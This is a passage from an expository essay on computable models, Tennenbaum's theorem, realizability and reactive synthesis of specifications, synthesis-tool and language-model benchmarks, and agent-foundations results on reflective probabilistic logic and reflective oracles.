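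Gödel likewise proved completeness by choosing an infinite path through a tree of finite structures. This step relies on weak König's lemma, the principle that every infinite binary tree has an infinite path. Dean reports that, for theories whose axioms a program can list, the completeness theorem is equivalent to this lemma over RCA₀, a weak theory that guarantees little more than the existence of computable sets. Therefore, no proof of the completeness theorem can avoid the non-computable step.

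### Rabin, Putnam and Tennenbaum

The specification with L has infinitely many requirements, so it does not answer Bernays's question about single formulas. Michael Rabin answered that question in 1958 with GB⁻, which is Gödel–Bernays set theory without the axiom that an infinite set exists. GB⁻ has finitely many axioms, so they can be combined into one sentence. Rabin proved that if GB⁻ has a model whose objects are natural numbers, no program can list the pairs in the model's membership relation, let alone decide whether a given pair is in it. The reason is roughly the same as for L. GB⁻ proves that every set of numbers definable in arithmetic exists as a class, so each of its models contains an object that separates the programs with output 1 from those with output 0. The model's membership relation determines which side each program is on.

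Hilary Putnam showed in 1957 that the Δ⁰₂ result is, in his words, "best possible". There are finite consistent sets of sentences for which every model on the natural numbers has a relation that is neither Σ⁰₁ nor Π⁰₁. A relation is Σ⁰₁ if a program can confirm every case in which it holds, and Π⁰₁ if a program can confirm every case in which it does not. A program can therefore settle a Σ⁰₁ relation by starting with the guess "no" and changing its guess at most once, and a Π⁰₁ relation by doing the same starting from "yes". Every model of Putnam's examples on the natural numbers has a relation that neither method can settle.

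Arithmetic is different because its intended model, the natural numbers with ordinary addition and multiplication, is computable. Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that this is the only computable model of Peano arithmetic, up to a renaming of its objects. There are as many countable nonstandard models as there are real numbers, as *On Non-Standard Models of Peano Arithmetic and Tennenbaum's Theorem* (2013) recounts. Neither addition nor multiplication is computable in any of them, as Maia (2026) notes in *Escaping Tennenbaum's Theorem and a Strong Jump Inversion Theorem*.

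To prove this, we find a copy of L inside the nonstandard model. Let pₖ be the prime number with index k. For every ordinary n, there is a number such that, for every k up to n, pₖ divides it if program k outputs 1 within n steps and does not divide it if program k outputs 0 within n steps. The product of the primes pₖ for which program k outputs 1 within n steps, with k up to n, is one such number. By the overspill lemma, the model also has such a number c for some nonstandard n. Since n is larger than every ordinary number, c works for all ordinary programs, and "pₖ divides c" labels each of them as the specification for L requires.

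If addition in the model were computable, we could decide whether 3 divides c by searching for an element d such that d + d + d, d + d + d + 1, or d + d + d + 2 equals c. The search always succeeds because Peano arithmetic proves that division with a remainder is always possible. The same method works for every pₖ, so we could compute the labels, which is impossible.

Tennenbaum's theorem gives engineers a way to exclude unintended models that first-order axioms alone cannot exclude. If a specification includes Peano arithmetic and the engineer also requires the system to compute addition, the ordinary numbers are the only model left. The controller's specification contains too little arithmetic for this to work. Its model with nonstandard steps, in which the button is down at every ordinary step, is computable. If even numbers represent the ordinary steps and odd numbers represent the others,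 a simple program can decide the order, B and W.

### The choice of basic relations

Whether a theory has a computable model also depends on which relations it takes as basic. Pakhomov rewrites a set theory in terms of a three-place relation S, with x ∈ y defined as ∀z S(x, y, z). Each relation is definable from the other, so both versions can express the same things. But a program that decides S does not thereby decide membership, because that would require checking infinitely many values of z. Pakhomov proves that if a program can list the axioms of a consistent extension of the rewritten theory, that extension has a computable model. Peano arithmetic and a theory of finite sets are likewise definable in terms of each other, so Peano arithmetic also has a rewritten version with a computable nonstandard model.

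Maia extends the result to Peano arithmetic with all true sentences of any fixed level of complexity added. Pakhomov had shown that the result fails if one adds all true sentences of arithmetic. Maia also reports that Lutz and Walsh found a theory that has no computable model, whatever basic relations one chooses for it. Rewriting helps an engineer only if the system's users will ask about S and not about membership.

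### How easy existence is, given consistency

Dean concludes that Frege was right that consistency is as hard to establish as it can be, because the problem of consistency is Π⁰₁-complete. Dean also concludes that Hilbert was right that existence is as easy as it can be once consistency is given, based on the Δ⁰₂ theorem and Putnam's proof that it cannot be improved.

"Easy" is a surprising word here because, by the measure Dean uses, deciding the relations of a model can be harder than deciding whether a specification is consistent. A program can settle consistency by starting with the answer "yes" and changing it at most once, if a contradiction turns up. Putnam's examples have no model whose relations can all be settled this way.

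A 1972 result by Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare, which Dean mentions in a note, supports his contrast better. The jump of a set X is the halting problem for programs that can look up whether any given number is in X. It is at least as hard as the ordinary halting problem, and X is low if its jump is no harder. Jockusch and Soare proved that if a program can list the axioms of a consistent theory, the theory has a complete extension that is low, and so a model whose relations are low. (Dean's note mistakenly equates the extension itself, rather than its jump, with the halting problem.) Access to a low set is not enough to solve the halting problem, whereas a general test for consistency would be, so by this measure deciding the relations of a suitable model is strictly easier than deciding consistency in general.

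Proving that the model exists also takes few assumptions. RCA₀ with weak König's lemma is enough, and any consistency statement provable in this theory is already provable in primitive recursive arithmetic.

Neither result means that a consistency proof gives an engineer most of what is needed to build the model. The proof shows only that the specification is consistent, but Lindenbaum's construction also requires determining whether it would stay consistent as each new sentence is added. The specification with L, for example, is easy to prove consistent, but no program can compute a model of it. Conversely, Dean's first claim is about the general problem, so it does not imply that any particular specification is hard. Primitive recursive arithmetic proves the consistency of Hilbert's axioms for geometry without the stronger continuity axioms. The remaining axioms have no finite model, but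 Alfred Tarski's work implies that they have a computable one.

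## Whether one system can meet the specification in every environment

Even a computable model of the controller's specification is a single history in which the button presses are already fixed, so it does not show whether one rule for the machine would work for every sequence of presses.

### Three conditions of increasing strength

Write b for a whole infinite sequence of inputs, w for a whole sequence of outputs, and φ(b, w) for the claim that the two together satisfy the specification. An engineer who calls a specification achievable could mean any of three things:

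- Some behaviour satisfies it, so there are b and w such that φ(b, w). This is satisfiability.
- Every input sequence has a suitable output sequence, so for every b there is a w such that φ(b, w).
- One strategy f works for every input sequence, so φ(b, f(b)) holds for every b. The output at step t may depend only on the inputs at steps 0 to t. This is realizability.

A strategy that realizes a specification produces a satisfying output sequence for every input sequence, so realizability implies the other two conditions, but neither of them implies realizability. S1 and S2 are satisfiable together, but not if the operators hold the button down at every step. S1 then keeps the machine idle for ever, which makes S2 false. No output sequence satisfies the specification for this input sequence, so the specification fails even the second condition.

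Now replace S1 and S2 by G(w ↔ Xb), which requires the machine to work at a step exactly when the button is down at the next step. Every input sequence has a suitable output sequence, which is the input sequence shifted one step earlier. But no strategy can produce it, because the environment can see whether the machine works and then keep the button up at the next step if it does, or down if it doesn't. Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem use a formula of this form as their typical example in *Debugging Formal Specifications Using Simple Counterstrategies*. If a strategy could depend on future inputs, it could choose a suitable w for each b, and the second and third conditions would be equivalent.

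Exchanging the inputs and outputs can therefore make an unrealizable formula realizable. When b is the input and w the output, G(b ↔ Xw) only requires the machine to repeat the last input, which takes one bit of memory. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) gives the example G(r ↔ Xg), where the environment sends a request r and the system grants it one step later. The paper correctly calls this formula realizable, but its formal definition assigns r to the system and g to the environment, evidently by mistake. Under that assignment, the system would have to predict the environment's next move, so the formula would be unrealizable.

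The rule "run the machine exactly when the button is up" also requires the controller to read the button before it sets the output in each step. If it had to set the output first, the operators could press the button whenever the machine was about to run, so the only way to obey S1 would be never to run the machine. The weaker requirement G(b → X¬w) avoids this problem by allowing the machine one step to stop.

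A satisfiability check misses many such errors. Könighofer and colleagues found in their case study that many unrealizable specifications were satisfiable.

### Specifications as infinite games

In *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems* (1989), Abadi, Lamport and Wolper studied what goes wrong when a specification constrains something the system does not control. Lamport later recalled, in a note on the paper, that several people had reached the idea of realizability independently around that time.

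Here, a system is a function from finite histories to next states. A specification is realizable if some such function produces only runs that the specification permits. Letting the system choose at random among several next states would not change which specifications are realizable.

In the model used by Abadi and colleagues, the environment can act at any time, even repeatedly before the system responds. This makes even modest requirements unrealizable. If a register must eventually contain 1, for example, an endless stream of environment actions can prevent the system from ever writing to it. The requirement becomes realizable if we count only fair runs, in which a system that remains ready to act eventually does so. Abadi and colleagues show how to reduce this fair version of the problem to the ordinary one by adding to the specification certain behaviours in which the environment prevents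 the system from acting.

The specification defines a game between the environment and the system, which take turns choosing the next state. Repeating the current state counts as a pass, and the system may change the state only after the environment has passed. The system wins if it keeps to this rule and the resulting infinite behaviour satisfies the specification. A specification is realizable exactly when the system has a winning strategy, one that wins whatever the environment does.

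Abadi and colleagues call a specification weakly realizable if, for every deterministic environment, at least one behaviour possible in that environment satisfies the specification. An engineer who knows the environment's program then needs to produce only that behaviour. Weak realizability is stronger than having a satisfying output sequence for every fixed input sequence, because a deterministic environment can react to outputs. G(w ↔ Xb) is not weakly realizable, because one environment always sets the button to the opposite of what the machine just predicted.

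A specification is weakly realizable exactly when the environment has no winning strategy in the game, but the system may not have one either. In 1953 David Gale and Frank Stewart used the axiom of choice to construct infinite games in which neither player has a winning strategy, so some specifications are weakly realizable but not realizable.

Abadi and colleagues knew only artificial examples of such specifications. This is explained by Donald Martin's 1975 proof that in every Borel game, one of the players has a winning strategy. The Borel sets of behaviours are the sets one can build, using complements and countable unions, from sets whose membership depends on a finite initial part of the behaviour. GF w defines a Borel set because it requires that for every n the machine works at some later step m, and a finite part of the behaviour determines whether it works at step m. Every other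 LTL formula also defines a Borel set. So for any LTL specification, either one system succeeds in all environments or one environment strategy defeats all systems. If an LTL specification is unrealizable, there is therefore a deterministic environment in which no system can meet it, even a system designed with knowledge of that environment's program.

### How much harder realizability is than consistency

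Determinacy, the property that Martin proved, also limits how hard it is to decide realizability. A specification is consistent if there is a behaviour that it allows. Whether this holds is a Σ¹₁ question because it takes one "there is" over infinite sequences. The superscript 1 means that the quantifiers range over infinite sequences rather than numbers. A specification is realizable if there is a strategy for which every run is correct. This is a Σ¹₂ question, with a "there is" followed by a "for all". By determinacy, it is equivalent to whether every environment strategy allows a correct run, which is a Π¹₂ question, with the quantifiers in the opposite order. Realizability has both forms, so it is Δ¹₂, which makes it easier than Σ¹₂ questions in general but still harder than consistency.

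The definition of realizability also allows strategies that no program can compute. Suppose a specification requires the output at step n to be 1 if program n halts and 0 if it does not. A function with these values exists, so the specification is realizable, but no machine can compute the function. Abadi and colleagues accept this and describe realizability as necessary but not sufficient for a real implementation. Similarly, a consistent theory can have models without having a computable one.

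Abadi and colleagues next consider finite specifications, which have two parts. A transition system with finitely many states specifies which steps are possible, and a Büchi automaton specifies which infinite runs are acceptable. A Büchi automaton is a finite automaton that accepts an infinite sequence if it can read the sequence while passing through a designated state infinitely often. If any system satisfies a specification of this kind, so does one with finitely many states.

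Suppose a process can always perform action a or action b together with a partner, and the specification requires both actions to occur infinitely often. The specification is consistent, since the actions can alternate. It is realizable if the process decides which action to offer, because it can offer a and b in turn, but unrealizable if the partner chooses, because the partner may choose a every time. An engineer who verifies a design without noticing who chooses may build a system that deadlocks.

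A program checks consistency by searching for a path to a designated state and a loop from that state back to itself. This problem is NLOGSPACE-complete, so a nondeterministic program can solve it with memory that grows as the logarithm of the specification's size. Realizability is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Abadi and colleagues give an algorithm that decides realizability in exponential time (EXPTIME) and constructs a satisfying program if one exists.

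### Church's problem and its solution

In 1957, Church posed the general problem of constructing a circuit that meets a given requirement on infinite input and output sequences, or determining that no such circuit exists. Computer scientists now call this reactive synthesis. J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved it in 1969 for requirements in a logic that quantifies over steps and over sets of steps. They proved that one of the two players, the system or its environment, always has a winning strategy that needs only finite memory, and that an algorithm can determine which player has it and construct it.

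Every LTL formula translates into this logic, so if a finite LTL specification is realizable, a finite circuit satisfies it and a program can find that circuit. First-order logic gives a much weaker guarantee, because a consistent first-order specification may have only infinite or uncomputable models.

In 1989 Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved that synthesis from LTL is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the algorithm takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Satisfiability for LTL is only PSPACE-complete.

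| Form of the specification | Consistency | Realizability |
|---|---|---|
| Transition system and Büchi automaton | NLOGSPACE-complete | PSPACE-hard, in EXPTIME |
| LTL formula | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

One of the two exponentials comes from translating the formula into an automaton, which may need about 2ⁿ states for a formula of length n. The other comes from making this automaton deterministic for the game. The original automaton makes guesses about the future. For FG w, for example, it guesses the step from which the machine will work without a break. A program checking satisfiability chooses the whole behaviour, so it can make the guess come true. In a game, the environment's later inputs may prove the guess wrong, so the deterministic automaton must track all the guesses at once, which can take about 2 to the power of 2ⁿ states. For n = 10, this is 2¹⁰²⁴, or more than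 10³⁰⁸.

### Solving a safety game

The games are easier to solve for safety requirements, which a system can violate only at a particular step. Suppose a server keeps a queue of requests. At each step, the environment adds 0, 1 or 2 requests, and the server then completes at most one. The specification requires that no more than 3 requests are pending after the server's turn. It is satisfiable, because the queue stays empty if no requests arrive.

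The state of the game is the number p of pending requests. The algorithm starts with the set of all permitted states, Z₀ = {0, 1, 2, 3}, and repeatedly removes any state from which the environment can force the queue out of the set. Formally, p is in Zₙ₊₁ if p is in Zₙ and, for every number of arrivals, the server has a response that leads to a state in Zₙ. The server's best response is to complete a request, so p increases by 1 in the worst case, when two requests arrive.

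| Round | State removed | Where two arrivals lead | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | None |

After four rounds no state is left, so the specification is unrealizable. Starting with an empty queue, the environment wins by adding two requests at every step, which leaves four pending after the fourth step. A larger queue would only delay this. If the limit were 1,000 requests, the algorithm would need 1,001 rounds to reach the same result, and a 1,000-step test would find no violation.

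If at most one request can arrive per step, the server can complete one request for each arrival, so p never has to increase. The first round removes no states, and the server wins from every state.

The algorithm stops when there are finitely many states, because each round either removes a state or leaves the set unchanged. If any states remain, the system has a strategy from each of them, which is to answer every input with a move that stays in the set. This strategy needs no memory beyond the current state. From each removed state, the environment has an input for which every system response leads to a violation or to a state removed earlier. Therefore, from any given state, one of the two players can win, and the proof does not need Martin's theorem.

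S2 is not a safety requirement, because a machine that has been idle for a million steps can still start working. *Debugging Unrealizable Specifications with Model-Based Diagnosis*, by Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem, describes the nested loops needed to check whether a system can meet such requirements. An inner loop collects the states from which the system can force the machine to work. An outer loop discards all other states and starts again, because the machine must work infinitely often. If the specification also contains GF assumptions about the environment, another loop allows the system to wait while the environment fails to fulfil one of them.

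Numerical inputs can give a game infinitely many moves. *Realizability Modulo Theories*, by Rodríguez and Sánchez, gives an example in which the environment chooses a number x at each step and the system responds with a number y. If x < 2, then y must be greater than 1 at the next step, and if x ≥ 2, then y must be less than x at the same step. Over the real numbers, the system can always answer 1.5. Over the integers, the environment wins by choosing 0 and then 2, because no integer lies between 1 and 2.

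Rodríguez and Sánchez solve such games by sorting the moves into finitely many kinds. In the integer version, it only matters whether x is less than, equal to or greater than 2. Their method decides realizability for many kinds of arithmetic, as long as each comparison uses only numbers from a single step. The problem is undecidable when a system can store unbounded numbers from one step to the next, and *Full LTL Synthesis over Infinite-State Arenas* (2025) presents a method that works only for some such specifications.

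### Finding the cause of unrealizability

An engineer who writes an unrealizable specification has usually imagined a system that satisfies it. A counterstrategy, a winning strategy for the environment, shows why that system fails. Könighofer and colleagues built a tool that uses a counterstrategy to play the environment, while the engineer plays the system by choosing its outputs. The engineer always loses, but can see when the requirements became impossible to satisfy.

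A countertrace is a fixed input sequence for which no output sequence meets the specification, such as a button that stays down or two arrivals at every step. It is easier to follow than a strategy that reacts to the machine. G(w ↔ Xb) has no countertrace, because the environment can win only by reacting to the machine. Checking whether a countertrace exists can be very slow, so Könighofer and colleagues use a faster search that sometimes misses an existing one.

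They also look for a minimal conflicting subset, a set of requirements that is unrealizable but becomes realizable if any one of them is removed. Removing irrelevant requirements shortens the specification but can make the game harder to follow, because the system has more possible moves, so the tool also removes irrelevant outputs.

Fixing one conflict may leave others. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has two inputs and two outputs and the following requirements:

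- P1: whenever the first input is 0, the first output is 1.
- P2: whenever the first input is 1, the first output is 0.
- P3: infinitely often, both outputs equal the corresponding inputs.

P1 conflicts with P3 because the first input may always be 0, and P2 conflicts with P3 because the same input may always be 1. An engineer who sees only the first conflict might weaken P1, but P2 and P3 would still conflict. A repair has to change at least one requirement in every minimal conflict, so the engineer must weaken either P3 alone or both P1 and P2. The controller has a single minimal conflict, between S1 and S2, so weakening either one is enough.

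The same method helps if a system satisfies its specification but behaves in a way the engineer did not want. The engineer corrects the outputs in a recording of the behaviour, and the tool adds the corrected response as a new requirement. If the specification is still realizable, the original was incomplete, and the new requirement repairs it. If it is no longer realizable, the tool shows which existing requirements rule out the desired response.

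### Repair by adding assumptions

The engineer may not want to weaken either S1 or S2, since both are reasonable. The alternative is to assume that the operators release the button infinitely often. The specification becomes

GF ¬b → (G(b → ¬w) ∧ GF w).

The rule w = ¬b now satisfies the specification. It obeys S1 by definition, and if the button is up infinitely often, the machine works infinitely often. *Detecting Unrealizability of Distributed Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Finkbeiner and Tentrup, 2015) describes earlier methods that use counterstrategies to suggest such assumptions.

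Every winning strategy obeys S1 in all circumstances, even though the formula also permits some individual behaviours that break S1. In those behaviours, the machine works with the button down, and the button later stays down for ever. A strategy that ever broke S1 would not be winning, because the operators could keep the button released from then on, making the assumption true and S1 false.

*Composing Specifications* (Lamport and Abadi, 1993) addresses a mismatch between a specification's formula and its implementations. A specification of the form "assumption implies guarantee" permits behaviours in which the system breaks its guarantee first and the environment breaks its assumption later, although no correct implementation could allow them. Lamport and Abadi first restricted the specification to its realizable part, and later replaced the implication with a temporal operator meaning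 roughly that the guarantee holds for as long as the assumption does.

An assumption that the environment can break at a definite step carries a different risk. Suppose we assume that at most one request arrives per step. If two requests ever arrive together, the assumption is false for the whole behaviour, and the server is allowed to ignore every request from then on. An engineer who wants the server to recover must require this separately.

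The most dangerous assumptions are those that the system itself can falsify. Suppose an engineer notices that the queue is usually empty at night, and assumes that it is empty infinitely often:

GF(p = 0) → G(p ≤ 3).

A server that never completes a request satisfies this specification, even if two requests arrive at every step. If no requests arrive, the queue stays empty and the requirement holds. If at least one arrives, the queue is never empty again, so the assumption is false. A synthesis program may well return this useless server.

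Könighofer and colleagues similarly prove that replacing any assumption with a false statement makes every specification realizable, so their method for locating errors looks only for faulty guarantees. The safest assumptions mention only inputs, which the system does not control. If an assumption has to mention outputs, the engineer should check that the environment can still fulfil it from every state the finished system can reach. The server that does nothing fails this check after the first request.

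An assumption may be false in practice. If an operator tapes the button down, for example, no controller can satisfy both S1 and S2. For the queue, the engineer could enforce the assumption with a gate that admits only one request per step, but the specification would then have to state what happens to the rejected requests.

### Several components with different information

A system often consists of several components that each receive only some of the inputs. Each component needs a strategy that depends only on the inputs it receives, and together the strategies must satisfy the specification. Finkbeiner and Tentrup give an example in *Detecting Unrealizable Specifications of Distributed Systems* with two components that cannot communicate. One receives an input a and the other receives an input b. The specification requires the component that receives b to output the value of a one step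 later. A single controller that received both inputs could do this, but the two components cannot. Suppose a is always true in one input sequence and always false in another, while b is the same in both. The component that receives b must behave identically in the two cases, so its output is wrong in at least one of them.

The Byzantine Generals' Problem is similar. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who tell each other what they received. One of the three is a traitor and may lie. A loyal lieutenant has to obey a loyal commander, and if the commander is the traitor, the two lieutenants have to agree. Suppose one lieutenant receives an order to attack, and the other reports an order to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the commander gave different orders or the other lieutenant is lying. He must attack, because the commander may be loyal. But if the commander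 gave different orders, the other lieutenant must retreat by the same reasoning, so the two loyal lieutenants disagree. No strategies satisfy the specification, and the same is true whenever at least a third of the participants may be faulty.

Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1990 that no algorithm decides realizability for distributed systems in general. According to Finkbeiner and Tentrup, the problem is decidable if the system has no information fork, a pair of components that each see information hidden from the other. Pipelines and rings have no information forks, but the two components that see a and b form one.

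For other systems, an engineer can run two searches, as with a prover and a model finder. One looks for strategies of increasing size. The other, which Finkbeiner and Tentrup developed, looks for a finite set of input sequences such that any choice of strategies fails on at least one of them. Their prototype found such a set within a few seconds for the three generals and for the CAP theorem, which states that a distributed service cannot simultaneously keep its nodes consistent, answer every request and tolerate a broken network. But some unrealizable specifications have only infinite counterexamples, so both searches may run forever.

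### Synthesis tools in 2025 and 2026

For a single component, synthesis works much better in practice than its doubly exponential bound suggests. Křetínský and colleagues tested four programs on 1,585 LTL specifications from SYNTCOMP, an annual competition for synthesis tools, with a limit of 30 minutes each.

| Tool | Realizability decided | Circuit task solved |
|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,375 |
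| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | 1,273 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,213 |

The specifications divide sharply into easy and hard ones, which the average does not show. All the tools solved 924 of them in under 10 seconds, while 128 were not solved by any tool. *SemML*, the earlier version, ended Strix's years of dominance in the competition's realizability tracks. Both versions of SemML build only part of the automaton at a time and use machine learning to guess which part matters. A wrong guess slows the program down but does not affect correctness, because the program still has to find a winning strategy in the part it has built.

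Language models have improved quickly at the same task. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) used 433 specifications that the competition lists as realizable. The conventional tool ltlsynt solved 396 of them within 10 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 229 with one attempt at each and a moderate reasoning budget.

Two months later, Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues (2026) reported in *Natural Synthesis* that the newer GPT-5.5 solved 1,467 of 1,586 specifications, while ltlsynt had solved 1,297 in the 2025 competition. The language model writes a circuit in Verilog, a hardware description language, and a model checker tests whether every behaviour of the circuit satisfies the specification. If one does not, the model checker returns it as a counterexample, and the language model tries again, up to two more times. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 specifications on its first attempt,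 and only 123 when it was not allowed to reason before answering.

The comparison leaves out SemML 2.0. Including it reduces the lead over conventional tools from 170 specifications to about 90, although the time limits and hardware differed. The comparison also lists the result of Egolf and colleagues as 229 of 1,586, but they tried only 433. The specifications are public, so some may have been in the language models' training data, although Schmitt and colleagues removed names and comments that might give hints.

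The individual solutions are still reliable, because the model checker proves each circuit correct regardless of how it was written. The method also covers unrealizable specifications. For these, the language model writes a circuit that acts as the environment, and the model checker confirms that it makes every system violate the specification. Determinacy guarantees that either the system or the environment always has a winning strategy. The full version of *Natural Synthesis (2026)* reports that 752 of the 1,392 specifications solved at the first attempt were unrealizable.

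This guarantee no longer holds when one design has to work for any number of clients, because both synthesis and verification are then undecidable. Schmitt and colleagues tried 57 specifications of this type and found designs for up to 38 of them. They could check each design only for particular numbers of clients, up to the competition's largest, so a design that passed may still fail with more clients.

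## Existence and impossibility proofs for idealised agents

In the games of the controller and the queue, the environment did not depend on how the system reasons. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideally rational agents, also consider agents that reason about themselves or about other agents that reason about them. They list properties that such an agent should have and ask whether anything can have all of them. Some proofs use a fixed-point theorem to show that a suitable object exists, some give an explicit algorithm, and some derive a contradiction from the list.

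### Probabilities that describe themselves

An agent that cannot tell whether a mathematical sentence is true can assign it a probability. Ideally, it could also reason about its own probabilities, so its language needs a symbol for them. The logician Alfred Tarski proved in 1936 that a language that can express arithmetic cannot similarly define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express a sentence that denies its own truth. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, announced a "loophole" in this theorem. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) credits the result to Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász.

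*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains their requirements. Take a theory T that can code its own sentences as numbers, and add a symbol P to its language. P(φ) is the probability that the agent assigns to φ, and P('φ') is the expression inside the language that is meant to denote this number. The assignment should have three properties:

- Coherence: one can give the models of the language weights that add up to 1, so that P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true.
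- Trust in T: P(φ) = 1 for every sentence φ of T.
- Reflection: if a < P(φ) < b for rational numbers a and b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

Coherence is defined in terms of models, but one can check it from the sentences alone. P is coherent if tautologies have probability 1, contradictions have probability 0, equivalent sentences have equal probabilities, and P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ). The proof randomises Lindenbaum's construction. Whenever the current set of sentences leaves φ undecided, φ is added with its probability under P conditional on that set, and otherwise ¬φ is added. The result is a random complete consistent theory that contains φ with probability P(φ). By the completeness theorem, each of these theories has a model.

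The reflection property is an "if … then" statement, and no assignment satisfies the stronger "if and only if" version. Let G be a sentence equivalent to P('G') < 1. If P(G) < 1, then the assignment gives P('G') < 1 probability 1, so P(G) = 1, a contradiction. If P(G) = 1, then P('G') < 1 also has probability 1, and the stronger version implies P(G) < 1, which is again a contradiction.

The weaker version permits P(G) = 1. It requires only that P('G') > 0.9, P('G') > 0.99 and so on all have probability 1. In almost all the models, by weight, P('G') is then below 1 by less than every fraction 1/n. These models contain nonstandard numbers, like the time lines with steps after all the ordinary ones. Similarly, a sentence equivalent to "my probability is less than 0.3" must have probability exactly 0.3. In models with a total weight of 0.3, the value of the symbol P for this sentence is infinitesimally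 below 0.3, and in the rest it is 0.3 or infinitesimally above.

To show that such an assignment exists, let A be the set of coherent assignments that give every sentence of T probability 1. Each P in A is described by the sentences a < P('φ') < b, for every φ and every rational interval (a, b) that contains P(φ). Let f(P) be the set of assignments in A that give all these sentences probability 1. P has the reflection property exactly when P belongs to f(P).

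Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies to functions that assign a set of points to each point, guarantees that some P belongs to f(P). All its conditions hold here. A is non-empty, compact and convex (it contains every weighted average of its members). Each f(P) is also convex, and it is non-empty because T does not constrain the new symbol, so we can take any model of T and interpret the symbol by the values of P. Finally, f has a closed graph, which means that if P₁, P₂, … converge to P, and members of f(P₁), f(P₂), … converge to Q, then Q belongs to f(P).

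Kakutani's theorem gives no way to compute P, and in this case no program can. The specification with the predicate L required a label for every program that outputs 1 or 0 on its own number, and no program can compute suitable labels. Suppose a program could compute P with an error of less than 1/4. If T contains enough arithmetic, it proves "program k outputs 1" whenever that is true, and refutes it whenever program k outputs 0. P therefore gives this sentence the value 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so we could compute the labels by rounding the program's estimates.

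The assignment is even further from computable if we require the intended model of arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves that no assignment definable in arithmetic fits Gaifman and Snir's framework, which interprets arithmetical sentences in the ordinary natural numbers. Any assignment in this framework gives true arithmetical sentences probability 1 and false ones probability 0, so an arithmetical definition of it would also define arithmetical truth, contrary to Tarski's theorem. This also rules out computing the assignment by trial and error, because every limit-computable relation is definable in arithmetic.

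A probability assignment with the reflection property cannot give probability 1 to the general statement that it has that property. According to the walkthrough, doing so leads to a contradiction. An Alignment Forum post makes a stronger claim in its title, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle*. Such an agent therefore satisfies its specification but cannot endorse the claim that it does, much as a consistent theory of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

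### Reflective oracles

The same paradox arises between two agents that predict each other. In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that correctly predict each other's choice. If the first shows heads, the second shows tails, but then the first would have shown tails too. Every combination fails similarly. If each program instead simulates the other, neither finishes.

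Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, give the programs access to an oracle, a device that answers questions no program could answer. One can ask it whether a machine M returns 1 with a probability greater than p, where M may flip coins and consult the same oracle. For machines that halt with probability 1 and return 0 or 1, a reflective oracle must satisfy these conditions:

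- If M returns 1 with a probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M returns 1 with a probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The last condition prevents the liar paradox. A machine could ask the oracle whether the machine itself will return 1 with probability above 1/2, then return the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the machine returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were less than 1/2, 1 − x would be more than 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, making x equal to 1. If x were more than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, making x equal to 0. So x must be exactly 1/2, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also points out.

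Reflective oracles are fixed points in the same sense as self-describing probabilities. The probabilities of the oracle's answers determine how every machine behaves, and that behaviour determines which answers the conditions permit. An oracle is reflective if its own answers are among those permitted. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists for all queries at once.

They also show how to find the answers for some finite sets of queries. Suppose there are n queries, each machine consults the oracle only about queries in the set, and no machine consults it more than B times. They construct a game with n(2B + 1) players. Any Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own, gives suitable answers.

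For the liar machine, n and B are both 1, so the game has three players. The main player represents the oracle's answer. It receives 0.5 if it chooses 0. If it chooses 1, it receives the probability that the machine returns 1. That probability depends on how often the oracle answers 1, but a player's payoff for an action cannot depend on how often that player chooses it. A second player therefore copies the main player's probability of choosing 1, and a third plays a version of Matching Pennies with the second to keep the copy accurate. In equilibrium, the main player chooses 1 with probability 0.5.

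An agent can use the oracle to choose the better of two actions. Suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, which we scale to utilities of 1 and 0.75. The agent asks the oracle about a machine that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₀ and u₁ are the expected utilities of the two actions. This probability is 0.375, below 1/2, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes action 0. The method still works when the utilities depend on other agents that use the same oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on their queries. In Matching Pennies, each agent shows heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

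*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) uses a version of the definition that also covers machines that may never halt. If a machine returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle must treat some fixed number between 0.3 and 0.5 as the machine's probability of returning 1. An agent can find this number to any accuracy by asking the oracle to compare it with 1/2, then with 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. No program can replace such an oracle, because the oracle's answers about ordinary programs would provide the uncomputable labels L.

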